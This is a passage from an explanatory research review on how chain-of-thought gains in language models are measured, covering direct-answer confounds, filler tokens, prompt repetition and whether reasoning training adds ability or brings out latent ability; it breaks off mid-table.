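The correction also has to cover both scores, because a better prompt may raise the chain-of-thought score too. Sin and colleagues tested some models with thinking mode on and off, and with and without the request for a justification. The table shows four of the results, with the last two columns calculated from the accuracies. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HMMT is a mathematics competition.

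| Model and benchmark | Direct | Direct, with justification after | Thinking | Thinking, with justification after | Gain without justification | Gain with justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B, GSM8K | 46.70% | 47.69% | 97.42% | 97.42% | 50.7 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, GPQA | 43.60% | 58.65% | 72.81% | 73.93% | 29.2 | 15.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BIG-Bench Hard | 60.87% | 70.60% | 85.38% | 93.80% | 24.5 | 23.2 |
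| Claude Haiku 4.5, HMMT February | 13.22% | 16.83% | 28.61% | 44.47% | 15.4 | 27.6 |

For Qwen3.5 9B on GPQA, the better prompt cut the reasoning gain almost in half. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, it raised both the direct and thinking scores by 8 to 10 points, which left the gain almost unchanged. Correcting only the direct score would have reduced that gain to 14.8 points. On HMMT, the gain grew by 12 points because the original prompt had lowered the thinking score more than the direct score.

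The pattern on HMMT also held on average across the 27 combinations of three commercial models and nine benchmarks. Asking for a justification raised direct scores by an average of 2.3 points and thinking scores by 4.3, so the gain from thinking grew by about 2 points. These models got their thinking mode from further training, so the figures may not carry over to an ordinary assistant given a chain-of-thought prompt.

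The original thinking prompt was flawed because it told the models to state the final answer immediately. As a result, Qwen3 8B left its thinking blank on 78% of the problems in AMC 8, a school competition, and scored 23.5%. When the prompt also asked for a justification, the model's score rose to 91.8%.

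## Direct-answer tests in which the model still reasons

A direct-answer score can also be too high, because many assistants write out some reasoning even when the prompt forbids it. On mathematics problems, this can hide almost all of the gain from reasoning.

### Reasoning with the thinking mode off

Lei and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and three sizes of Qwen3. All six models have a thinking mode, which makes them reason at length before responding. Users can switch it off, except in Gemini, where they can only turn it down to a minimum.

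One of the six test conditions left thinking on, and a second only switched it off. The other four also switched it off, and each added one thing: the words "Think step by step", permission for a very short lead-in without explanation, a strict instruction to "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning", or a prefilled response beginning "The answer is". The prefilling condition covered only four models.

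The questions were yes/no, multiple-choice or open-ended, and the open-ended ones came from GSM8K and MATH. Lei and colleagues measured the share of responses that contained only the answer, and the share with an explicit inference before the answer. A single calculation or comparison counted as an inference, but restating the question did not. GPT-5.5 judged the responses without knowing which model or condition they came from. On a sample of 600, it agreed with human annotators 98.8% of the time on average. The table shows the share of responses with an explicit inference.

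| Question type | Thinking off | Thinking off, strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

With thinking switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still made an explicit inference in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended problems. The form of the question also matters. When Lei and colleagues rewrote one set of numerical questions in three forms, Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to 62.5% of them in yes/no form, 10.5% in multiple-choice form and none in open-ended form. Two benchmarks can therefore show different reasoning gains partly because the model writes out reasoning more often on one benchmark's direct-answer test than on the other's.

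An experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, gives an idea of how much it can matter when a model still reasons in a direct-answer test. They fine-tuned one base model in three ways: on long reasoning, on ordinary short solutions, and on a mixture with a switch between the two. On MATH-500, the mixed model scored 86.1% with thinking on and 77.4% with it off, a gain of 9 points. The model trained only on long reasoning scored 86.7% and the one trained only on short solutions scored 53.1%, a difference of 34 points. With thinking off, the mixed model wrote about 2,970 tokens per problem, compared with 430 for the short-solution model.

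Some of the mixed model's advantage may come from real learning from the long examples, but the model clearly still reasoned with thinking switched off. It did so because it was trained on written reasoning, so helpfulness fine-tuning is not the only cause of reasoning in direct-answer tests. Wang and colleagues reduced this reasoning by improving the mix and order of training examples, which cut the length of responses with thinking off from 1,085 tokens to 585 without lowering accuracy.

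Researchers also use "no thinking" to mean different things. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) prefilled the thinking section with a statement that thinking was finished. The model then wrote a step-by-step solution in its visible response. With a limit of 700 tokens, it scored 51.3% on a set of competition problems, compared with 28.9% with ordinary thinking. This is good evidence that a short solution can beat a long one that gets cut off, but the title is easy to misread as a claim about direct answers. The grading instructions in *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (2025) classify a clean, textbook-style set of steps as no thinking, while Lei and colleagues would count the same response as explicit reasoning.

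### What the strict instruction costs

On open-ended problems, the strict instruction raised the share of bare answers from near zero to about 40% and lowered accuracy by about 15 points. These are averages over the five models whose thinking mode can be switched off completely, and results varied widely among them.

| Model | GSM8K: bare answers | GSM8K: change in accuracy | MATH: bare answers | MATH: change in accuracy |
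|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

Two of the models still reasoned when instructed to answer directly, and they lost almost nothing. The other three followed the instruction at least some of the time and lost about 25 points on average, so the 15-point figure understates the loss when a model does answer directly. Qwen3-32B shows the same pattern across benchmarks, with a large loss on GSM8K, where it usually complied, and a small one on MATH, where it usually didn't.

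Qwen3-235B probably still reasoned in many of its answers when given the strict instruction to answer directly. On open-ended problems, it scored about 85% under that instruction but only 41% when Lei and colleagues prefilled the start of its answer. The samples and the way of running the model differed somewhat, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Using the strict instruction as the direct-answer test would make reasoning look worthless to the model on GSM8K, where it scored 96.2% under that instruction and 95.6% when told to think step by step.

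### Lost reasoning or an unfamiliar format

Accuracy may have dropped under the strict instruction because the models needed the written steps, in which case the lower score fairly measures direct answering. Or it may have dropped because the unfamiliar format of a bare answer hid some of their ability. In that case, the original score makes the gain from reasoning look too small, and the lower score would make it look too large.

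The multiple-choice results favour lost reasoning as the explanation for the drop in accuracy. On social science questions, the strict instruction raised DeepSeek's share of bare answers from 2% to nearly 100%, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. On science and mathematics questions, the share rose from near zero to 95%, and accuracy fell by 5.5 points. The answer format was the same in every subject, so if bare answers lowered accuracy by themselves, the social science score should have fallen by a similar amount. However, a bare number may be a less familiar way to answer a word problem than a single letter is to answer a quiz, so the format could still lower scores on word problems.

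When a short lead-in was allowed, Qwen3-32B gave no strictly bare answers, yet it scored only 51.8% on GSM8K, close to its 44.4% under the strict instruction. On MATH it scored 36.9% with the lead-in, compared with 66.1% under the strict instruction, which it mostly did not follow. Its accuracy seems to depend more on whether it works through the problem than on whether its response contains only the answer.

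Experiments that require a format such as JSON show how much an awkward format lowers scores when the model may still reason. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that asking Qwen3-32B for one of four formats lowered its score on MATH-500 by 4 to 7 points. Three of the four commercial models they tested lost little or nothing on average. These losses are much smaller than Qwen3-32B's 49-point loss on GSM8K.

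But format can lower accuracy by much more than that. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 hard competition problems. The model solved 60% with free-form reasoning, 51% when the response only had to be valid JSON, and 34% when it had to fill in a long list of JSON fields. It solved 10% when it had to submit the answer through a function call, which in practice left no written reasoning.

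Fan also used a control that direct-answer tests could copy, a prose prompt that asked for the same content as the JSON fields. This separated the effect of the format from the effect of a longer prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored 54% with the prose prompt, so about 19 of the 28 points it lost on average under the long JSON prompt came from the format. It recovered most of the loss when it could reason before writing the JSON.

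That last control can't settle the question for bare answers, because a model that has already written its reasoning only has to copy the result. A better experiment would make the bare format familiar, through solved examples or light training on easy problems, and check that the model still writes no steps. If accuracy on hard problems then recovered, that would suggest the format had lowered it. Sorting the problems by the number of steps they need would also help, because an unfamiliar format should hurt one-step problems too, whereas the loss of written reasoning should mostly hurt long ones. Running the same test on the base model would show whether fine-tuning had made the format unfamiliar.

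Rewording the instruction is not enough to make a model answer directly. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% when asked to label a text's sentiment with just "positive" or "negative", and 79% with a chain of thought. The paper tested three versions of the direct prompt and concluded that the model cannot answer correctly without reasoning. But random guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 3% more likely means that most responses contained no readable label, perhaps because the model was still reasoning when it reached a length limit.

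The 51-point fall in open-ended accuracy under prefilling isn't a clean measure of lost reasoning either. DeepSeek left the prefilled answer box empty, unclosed or unreadable in a third of its responses, and Lei and colleagues marked all of those wrong, including one in which DeepSeek wrote "no" after an empty box. Qwen3-235B sometimes did its arithmetic inside the box, so prefilling didn't stop all of its reasoning.

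### Why "think step by step" stopped helping

Assistants were already reasoning without being asked in early 2023. *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared three prompts on GSM8K. The first added words after the question that call for an immediate answer, such as "the answer (Arabic numerals) is". The second gave only the question, and the third added "Let's think step-by-step".

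| Model | Words calling for an answer | Question only | "Let's think step-by-step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10.4% | not reported | 40.7% |
| ChatGPT | 44.0% | 75.8% | 74.4% |

Adding the step-by-step instruction to the bare question lowered ChatGPT's score by 1.4 points. The instruction didn't help because ChatGPT already wrote out steps without it. ChatGPT still benefited from written steps, scoring 30 points higher with the instruction than with the prompt that called for an answer, the same difference as for GPT-3.

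Even the 30 points may be too low for ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 solved 3% of GSM8K in the test with bare-answer examples described earlier. The model versions may differ, but ChatGPT's score of 44% in Chen's direct condition suggests that it often wrote some working there too.

ChatGPT's habit of writing out steps unprompted depended on the task. When asked to join the last letters of several words, it scored 2.6% with the question alone and 70.4% with the step-by-step instruction. Chen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had included arithmetic problems with step-by-step answers, and that ChatGPT had memorised the instruction that went with them. That would explain the pattern, but they had no access to the training data. Tuning alone can't explain the habit, because two later versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had also tuned did not write steps in the paper's example. The content of the training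 examples probably mattered more.

Later work found the same decline in newer models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) notes that modern instruction-tuned models are trained on many step-by-step examples and consistently write out steps unprompted. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that worked examples no longer improve the reasoning of recent strong models and mainly teach them the expected output format. It also found that common testing software had underestimated GSM8K scores for prompts without examples, which would have made the examples look more useful than they were. The title of a 2025 Wharton School report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, refers to the value of prompting a model to reason, which can fall even if reasoning itself remains just as useful.

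A simple formula shows why. If written steps help equally in every response, then

effect of the prompt = (share of responses with steps under the prompt − share with steps without it) × effect of the steps.

Suppose writing out reasoning steps raises a model's score by 40 points, and a prompt makes the model write them every time. The prompt adds 38 points if the model would otherwise write them 5% of the time, but only 2 points if it would otherwise write them 95% of the time, even though the steps add 40 points in both cases.

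Lei and colleagues' results for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K give three very different gains for one model on the same problems.

| Comparison | With more reasoning | With less reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on, against thinking off | 93.1% | 93.4% | −0.3 |
| "Think step by step", against no instruction | 94.2% | 93.4% | 0.8 |
| "Think step by step", against the strict instruction | 94.2% | 44.4% | 49.8 |

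In the first two comparisons, the model wrote out reasoning under both conditions. Only the third comes close to comparing reasoning with no reasoning, and part of the difference may arise because the model does worse in an unfamiliar format. To measure the effect of reasoning, researchers therefore have to check whether the responses contain any. *To CoT or not to CoT?* did a version of this in 2024 by recording how far into each response the answer began and changing the prompts to keep direct answers short.

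Prompting models to think step by step can still help where they answer briefly by default. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take some inference, the three Qwen models gave bare answers 69% to 100% of the time with thinking off, and the prompt raised their accuracy by 3.5 to 5.4 points. They also gave mostly bare answers on BoolQ, a yes/no reading test, but there the prompt slightly lowered their scores, so the written steps themselves don't seem to have helped.

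## Filler tokens and repeated prompts: extra tokens without reasoning steps

A chain of thought gives a model reasoning steps, but also more tokens to process before answering and a different context to answer in. Filler tokens help to separate these effects. They are meaningless text, such as a row of dots, placed between the question and the answer, so they add tokens but no reasoning. If they raised accuracy as much as a chain of thought does, the content of the steps couldn't explain the improvement. Even a small rise would mean that the ordinary direct-answer score understates what the model can do without written reasoning.

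### What filler can and cannot add

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer computes a hidden state for every token, using the previous layer's states for that token and the tokens before it. Results pass up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but never back down to a lower layer. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, so a calculation it makes before its first output token can pass through only about 60 layers in succession.

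A chain of thought removes this limit. When the model writes "48" as an intermediate result, 48 enters the bottom layer as a new token, and the model can use all its layers for the next step. A filler dot can't carry a result back this way, because it is the same dot whatever the model has computed. Adding a thousand dots lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but it doesn't let any of them run through more steps in sequence.

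*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) states this limit formally. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. A certain kind of circuit can solve these problems with a fixed depth and a size that grows no faster than some power of the input length n. Adding n² dots makes the circuit larger, but its size is still bounded by a power of n and its depth doesn't change, so the model stays within TC⁰. A long enough chain of thought can take it beyond that class. Most complexity theorists believe that some simple-looking problems lie outside TC⁰, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

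Parallel computation can still be useful. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual method is a series of divisions, each of which needs the remainder from the one before. For 352 and 128, it divides 352 by 128, which leaves 96, then 128 by 96, which leaves 32, then 96 by 32, which leaves 0, so the answer is 32. With enough filler tokens, a network could instead test a different divisor at each token in parallel, and a later layer could pick the largest one that divides both numbers.

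Filler can also make the prompt look unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, so a gain from filler doesn't by itself show that the model used the extra computation.

### No gain from dots for a helpful assistant

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested filler tokens on a 175-billion-parameter model tuned to be a helpful assistant. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and replaced the model's chains of thought with dots, up to the length of the longest chain it had written for the question. They read its answer from the probabilities of the option letters, so the model could not write out any steps before answering.

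The dots didn't raise accuracy on any of the eight tasks, and they slightly lowered it on some. A chain of thought had raised accuracy by 15 points on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, so the lack of improvement with dots there is good evidence that the gain came from the content of the steps. The other seven tasks are weaker evidence, because a chain of thought raised accuracy by less than 5 points on each, which left little gain for the dots to match.

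In a footnote, Lanham and colleagues mention that a chain of thought could also help through its style, which might lead the model to imitate a more careful author, as in the imitation account described earlier. They cite evidence against this idea from Wei and colleagues but don't test it themselves. An experiment with dots can't test it either, since dots don't resemble careful work.

Another of their experiments tested whether the model uses the content of its reasoning, by inserting a mistake into a chain of thought and letting the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of all people own at least four. When the inserted step said 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option. The altered reasoning looks just as careful as the original, so the model must have used the numbers in it.

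Lanham and colleagues also measured how much the model relied on its reasoning steps, by cutting the chains short at different points and checking how often the answer changed. A reliance of 0 in the table means the answer never changed.

| Task | Reliance on the steps | Chain-of-thought gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | −4.7 |
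| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 2.7 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 0.05 | 2.3 |
| ARC (Easy) | 0.02 | 0.8 |

The paper reports little correlation between how much a model relies on its written reasoning and how much that reasoning improves its accuracy. The correlation calculated from the paper's table is about 0.7 across all eight tasks, but about −0.1 without AQuA. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the written steps often changed the model's answer but hardly improved its accuracy, presumably because they led it to wrong answers almost as often as to right ones. A gain near zero therefore doesn't show that a model ignores its written reasoning.

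### GPT-4's gain and the dispute about it

Later in 2023, Sachan, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested more models. Each prompt contained three solved examples and an instruction to count to some number, or recite part of the alphabet, before answering. Sachan tested GPT-4 on four mathematics tasks, and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on some of them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit, and they often made mistakes in the filler, such as skipping a number. Filler also didn't help the GPT-3 family on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, where Sachan measured the probability of the correct answer because it should be less noisy than accuracy.

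Filler raised GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, by about 10 points. The gain was statistically strong and appeared again with a slightly different prompt. GPT-4 did not improve at continuing quadratic sequences, and its results on addition and greatest common divisors were noisy, with at most a weak improvement on addition. This pattern is odd if filler helps through parallel computation, because word problems mostly need one step after another, and finding common divisors is the standard example of a task that suits parallel work.

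The writer Gwern Branwen argued in the comments that filler should never help, because text that is the same for every question gives the model no information about the problem and can't record intermediate results. Branwen proposed the explanation described earlier, that such strange text makes GPT-4 revert to its pretraining behavior. If helpfulness training had made GPT-4 worse at GSM8K, filler would then restore some of the base model's ability. Branwen thought that GPT-3 was too weak to show the effect, and that Claude didn't show it because Anthropic trained it with feedback from an AI instead of human raters.

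Sachan doubted this for two reasons. It isn't obvious why strange text should resemble pretraining data more than fine-tuning data, except that pretraining data is broader. And filler didn't help GPT-3.5 or Claude, which had both been trained similarly. Sachan conceded, in favour of the idea, that ordinary openings such as "happy to help", which would be common in helpfulness data, had shown no strong effect, though Sachan had run only one experiment with them.

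Branwen replied that Claude's training really was different, because ChatGPT kept writing rhyming poems when asked for one that didn't rhyme, while Claude didn't have this problem. A commenter then tried putting about 30 lines of the letter "a" before this request. GPT-3.5 avoided rhyme in 4 of 5 poems with the extra lines and in 1 of 6 without them. A difference at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. If the effect is real, meaningless text can weaken a habit instilled by training. But GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler in mathematics, so this result doesn't show that filler restores mathematical ability. Branwen also cited GPT-4's lower calculus score after tuning as support, although tuning didn't significantly change its average across all the exams.

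Branwen also suggested that filler might cause GPT-4 to use better subnetworks for the problem. Many people believed that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. If the other models had no separate experts, this would explain why only GPT-4 benefited. Sachan replied that a disturbance could gain 10 points only if GPT-4 had been trained to route ordinary mathematics problems very badly.

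Other commenters preferred the simplest explanation, that the model uses the filler positions for extra computation. GPT-4 might have been just large enough to learn this in pretraining. Branwen objected that Claude 2 was nearly as capable as GPT-4, so the ability would have to appear within a very narrow range of capability, and that the ability should help on more than one benchmark. The same objection applies in part to Branwen's own first explanation, which also needs a reason why GPT-3.5 was unaffected.

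### Predictions that separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different results in experiments that nobody in the 2023 discussion had run.

| Experiment | Filler weakens helpfulness habits | Filler changes which experts the model uses | The model computes at the filler positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the filler before the question | Could still help | Could still help | No help |
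| Use a base model | Little or no gain | Gain if it has experts | Possible gain |
| Use a model without separate experts | Possible gain | No gain | Possible gain |
| Swap hidden states at the filler between two questions | Little effect on the answer | Little effect on the answer | Answer shifts towards the other question's |

The first experiment works because each token can draw only on earlier ones. The model therefore can't use filler placed before the question to work on the answer, but that filler still makes the prompt strange. The base model matters most for testing whether helpfulness fine-tuning hides abilities, because it hasn't had that fine-tuning and so has no abilities hidden by it.

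### Learning to use filler

Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that a transformer can learn to compute at filler positions. They trained a small network from scratch to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because their first digits add up to 10, as do their second digits. With lists of 12 items, the network reached 100% accuracy when dots preceded the answer. Without the dots it reached 66%, close to guessing, despite five times as many passes through the training data.

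Pfau and colleagues had to train the network on a mix of dot sequences and written solutions that listed the sum of every pair. The sums don't depend on one another, so the network could learn to compute one at each dot and then look for a matching third item. Networks trained only on dots stayed at about 71% with lists of 14 items, no better than without filler. When each step in the written solutions depended on the last, the skill didn't carry over to dots in eight of nine runs.

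This experiment involved no helpfulness fine-tuning, so filler can improve results without revealing an ability that such training had hidden. But the network had only 34 million parameters and learned a single artificial task. Pfau and colleagues thought the commercial models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, since most written reasoning is step by step.

Larger models have since benefited from filler tokens without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and required an immediate answer. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the problem raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45.2% to 51.0%. Dots and lorem ipsum text worked about as well. The score was 45.8% when the prompt mentioned filler but included none, so the instruction alone can't explain the gain.

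These results fit poorly with Branwen's account of why Claude 2 did not benefit from filler. Claude models are now among those that gain most from it, though their training has changed since 2023. GPT-4 barely changed in Greenblatt's test, going from 16.6% to 16.9%. Greenblatt did not use GSM8K and put the filler in the prompt, so GPT-4's 2023 gain may have been specific to GSM8K or to filler that the model wrote itself.

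*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) directly tests two of the predicted differences. On systems of short equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler before the question did not help on any of the tasks. The researchers also asked questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and replaced the hidden states at the filler dots with those from a question about a different fact. With 100 dots, the model then gave the other question's answer 13% of the time.

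A commenter had suggested such a swap in 2023, and Sachan had objected that the model might only be copying parts of the question into the filler positions. But Brauer and colleagues read numbers at those positions that weren't in the question, such as the atomic number of an element it named. When a question asked for the sum of two such numbers, the first appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. This is strong evidence that these models do part of the calculation at the filler positions.

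Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested filler at successive stages of training OLMo 2 13B, a model without separate experts, by adding 64 line breaks to school science questions. The line breaks lowered its score for most of pretraining and slightly raised it near the end. Throughout instruction tuning, the score stayed about 1 point higher with filler than without. If filler worked by undoing helpfulness training, the base model should not have gained, and the gain should have grown as tuning went on. But one point is only about 12 questions, and these questions need much less calculation than those in GSM8K.

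Filler can also act through the context. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 17 kinds of filler, including digits of pi and lists of animals. For Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication, the kinds that did the most harm without solved examples helped the most when the prompt included five or ten. If only the number of extra positions mattered, the kind of filler should make little difference. In the test without examples, some of the gain remained even when the filler positions could not draw on the question, so the model can't have been working on the problem at those positions.

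In the same study, lists of words cut the multiplication accuracy of another model, Qwen3.5-397B, from about 91% to near zero, because it wrote long answers instead of short ones. So Branwen was right that odd text can switch a model to different behaviour, though here the switch was harmful. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) offers another explanation, that meaningless tokens shift the activity inside the network's first layer. Adjusting that activity directly gives a similar improvement with no added text.

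For recent models, computation at the extra token positions best explains the largest gains, though context also contributes. GPT-4's 10-point gain in 2023 remains unexplained. The most useful experiment would be to test GPT-4's base version on GSM8K problems with and without filler, but OpenAI hasn't released that version publicly.

### Repeating the question

Repeating the prompt also adds tokens without reasoning steps. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) told seven models not to reason and gave them each prompt either once or twice. They used seven benchmarks and ran the three multiple-choice ones both with the options before the question and with the options after it, which makes 70 comparisons. Repetition was significantly better in 47 and significantly worse in none. Their significance threshold was lenient, but chance alone would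 produce only about seven significant differences, roughly half of them losses.

Leviathan and colleagues attribute the result to the order in which a transformer reads. If the options come before the question, the model processes them without access to the question. When the prompt appears twice, the model can use the question while processing the second copy of the options. As this explanation predicts, repetition helped more when the options came first. The benefit was largest in a task designed to test the idea, where the model read 50 names and then had to give the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task rose from 21% to 97%.

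This account doesn't require helpfulness fine-tuning to have hidden any ability. A base model processes the prompt in the same order, so it should have the same difficulty. The lower score is still a direct-answer shortfall, since a better prompt removes it, but the cause is the prompt's layout. Repeating the prompt didn't make the models' responses longer, so they probably hadn't started to write out steps.

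The researchers also padded the prompts with periods to the same length, which did not help. Later tests may have found gains from filler because these researchers told the models to ignore the periods, and because most of their models were older than those that gained most in Greenblatt's tests. Repetition and filler may also help different models for different reasons. On Greenblatt's competition problems, five copies of the problem raised Opus 4.5 to 51.2%, about the same as filler. Qwen3-235B rose from 31.6% to 35.8% with repeats, but only to 32.7% with filler. The weaker model seems to need the problem repeated, while extra tokens of any kind seem to be enough for the stronger one.

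Repeating the prompt can lower scores on some benchmarks. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that it raised the average score of a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, from 66.9% to 68.5% on seven benchmarks but lowered its MMLU score by 2.2 points. Repeating only the least predictable 15% or so of the tokens gave an average of 68.3%. This fits the explanation based on reading order, because most of the benefit came from repeating a few informative words.

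When Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt won only 5 of 28 comparisons and lost 1. They point out that written reasoning often begins by restating the question, so the model already reads it twice. Part of an ordinary chain-of-thought gain may therefore come from rereading the question.

For Opus 4.5, repeating the problem accounts for a fairly small part of the measured gain from reasoning. On Greenblatt's problems, the model solved 90.6% with reasoning and 45.2% without, a gain of about 45 points. Repeating the problem when the model answers without reasoning reduces the gain to about 39 points, if repetition doesn't also raise the score with reasoning.

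## Whether reasoning training adds ability or brings out what was there

Developers usually judge reasoning training by comparing a model's chain-of-thought accuracy before and after it. If the prompt left much of the earlier model's ability unused, a better prompt could have produced some of the measured gain without training. As with the chain-of-thought gain, the measured benefit is the true benefit plus the chain-of-thought shortfall before training, minus the shortfall after it.

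### Two tokens that match the effect of training

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that the shortfall before training can be very large. They split a response into its opening c, here the first one or two tokens, and its continuation y. For a prompt x,

P(c, y | x) = P(c | x) × P(y | x, c).

A base model may solve most problems when its answer starts with a certain opening, but rarely produce that opening on its own. Prefilling the answer with the opening shows how well the model continues from it, without changing the model's parameters.

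The researchers searched for good openings without using an answer key. They took 30 training problems from MATH and listed the 20 openings that the base model was most likely to write. They sampled 16 continuations for each pairing of opening and problem, then chose the opening after which the final answers agreed most. They measured agreement by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of samples with a given answer. Entropy is 0 if all 16 answers match and 1 if they split evenly between two. This method can fail, because answers can agree and still be wrong, but here the chosen opening ranked eighth of the 500 that the researchers later tested on MATH-500, 1.1 points behind the best.

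For the base version of Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was two fixed tokens that produce a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". This opening raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. The RL-Zero version, which has had reasoning training but no helpfulness fine-tuning, scored 75%. Reasoning training therefore seems to add 33 points over the plain base model, but the trained model scores 3 points lower than the base model with the opening.

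The prompt already told the model to solve the problem step by step, so the lack of such an instruction does not explain the 36-point shortfall. A shortfall also remained when the prompt included four solved problems. The base model then scored 39%, and adding a similar opening raised this to 68%.

In one problem, the 834 students who take music make up two thirds of a school, and the task is to find the total number of students. When the researchers fixed "Answer" as the opening word, the model immediately gave 1002. When they used "Okay", it worked through the problem and got 1251, the correct answer. Without a fixed opening word, the base model often started a new line with "Answer" or "Problem", and those responses were mostly wrong.

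The 3-point deficit doesn't show that training did any harm. The trained model scored 77.5% with a differently worded prompt and nearly the same opening, almost equal to the base model's best score. Its original score of 75% was therefore also slightly below what it could do.

### What the opening changes

Beginning responses with "Okay" raised their average length from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so the model might have done better just by writing more. Wang and colleagues tested this by cutting responses off at various lengths and grading what was left. The "Okay" responses did better at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Random openings also made responses longer but led to much lower scores. The longest responses, averaging about 11,500 tokens, began with a blank line and a random piece of code, and only 33% of them were correct.

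The researchers then had one model start a response and the other finish it. The base model scored 77.7% when it continued from the trained model's opening. The trained model scored only 43.7% when it continued from the base model's opening, close to the 41.7% that the base model scored alone. The first result is good evidence that the base model can finish a response once the trained model has started it. The second result is weaker evidence, because the opening in this test ran to just past the first blank line, and by then the base model could already have written a wrong answer.

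In the researchers' own training run, reasoning training raised the probability of the useful "Okay" opening from 14% to 65%. Given the same preceding text, the base and trained models differed most at the first two tokens and fairly little after that. When the researchers edited a single weight matrix in the base model to make the opening likely, accuracy was about the same as when they prefilled it.

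The measured effect of training can also depend on the prompt. After reasoning training, a larger model, Olmo-3-32B, scored 90% with the prompt used in training but 54% with another prompt that also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Prefilling the opening of the response raised the second score to 92%. Testing with only the second prompt would therefore have underestimated the trained model's ability.

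### Teaching a model to reason after "chicken"

"Okay" seems to work because of the model's training data. The last part of Olmo's pretraining included reasoning examples written by other models, and 83% of them began with "Okay". To test whether this association causes the effect, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of that data and repeated this part of the training.

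| Opening word after a blank line | Original data | "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Okay" also attached to short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

The figures are accuracies on MATH-500. Before the change, a model that had to begin with "Chicken" made up a problem about chicken nuggets. Afterwards, it solved the given problem. "Okay" still worked after the change, probably because the model had learned the association earlier in pretraining. It stopped working when the researchers also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay" before ordinary questions in the data.

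Instructions can acquire the same effect through training. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, the prompt "Think duck duck goose" scored 16.5%, compared with 14.9% for "Think step by step". An instruction therefore doesn't need to describe reasoning to bring it out. It may be enough that similar words came before reasoning in the training data.

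This explanation also suggests where the method should fail. The researchers found no useful opening for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored at most 2% with their standard prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote solutions by default and gained only 2 or 3 points. Olmo's hidden ability may come partly from other models' reasoning training, since Olmo was trained on reasoning that other models had written.

### Harder problems

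Two fixed tokens don't reproduce everything that Olmo-3-7B gained from reasoning training. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the accuracies.

| Benchmark | Base | Base with opening | After reasoning training | Benefit over plain base | Benefit over base with opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
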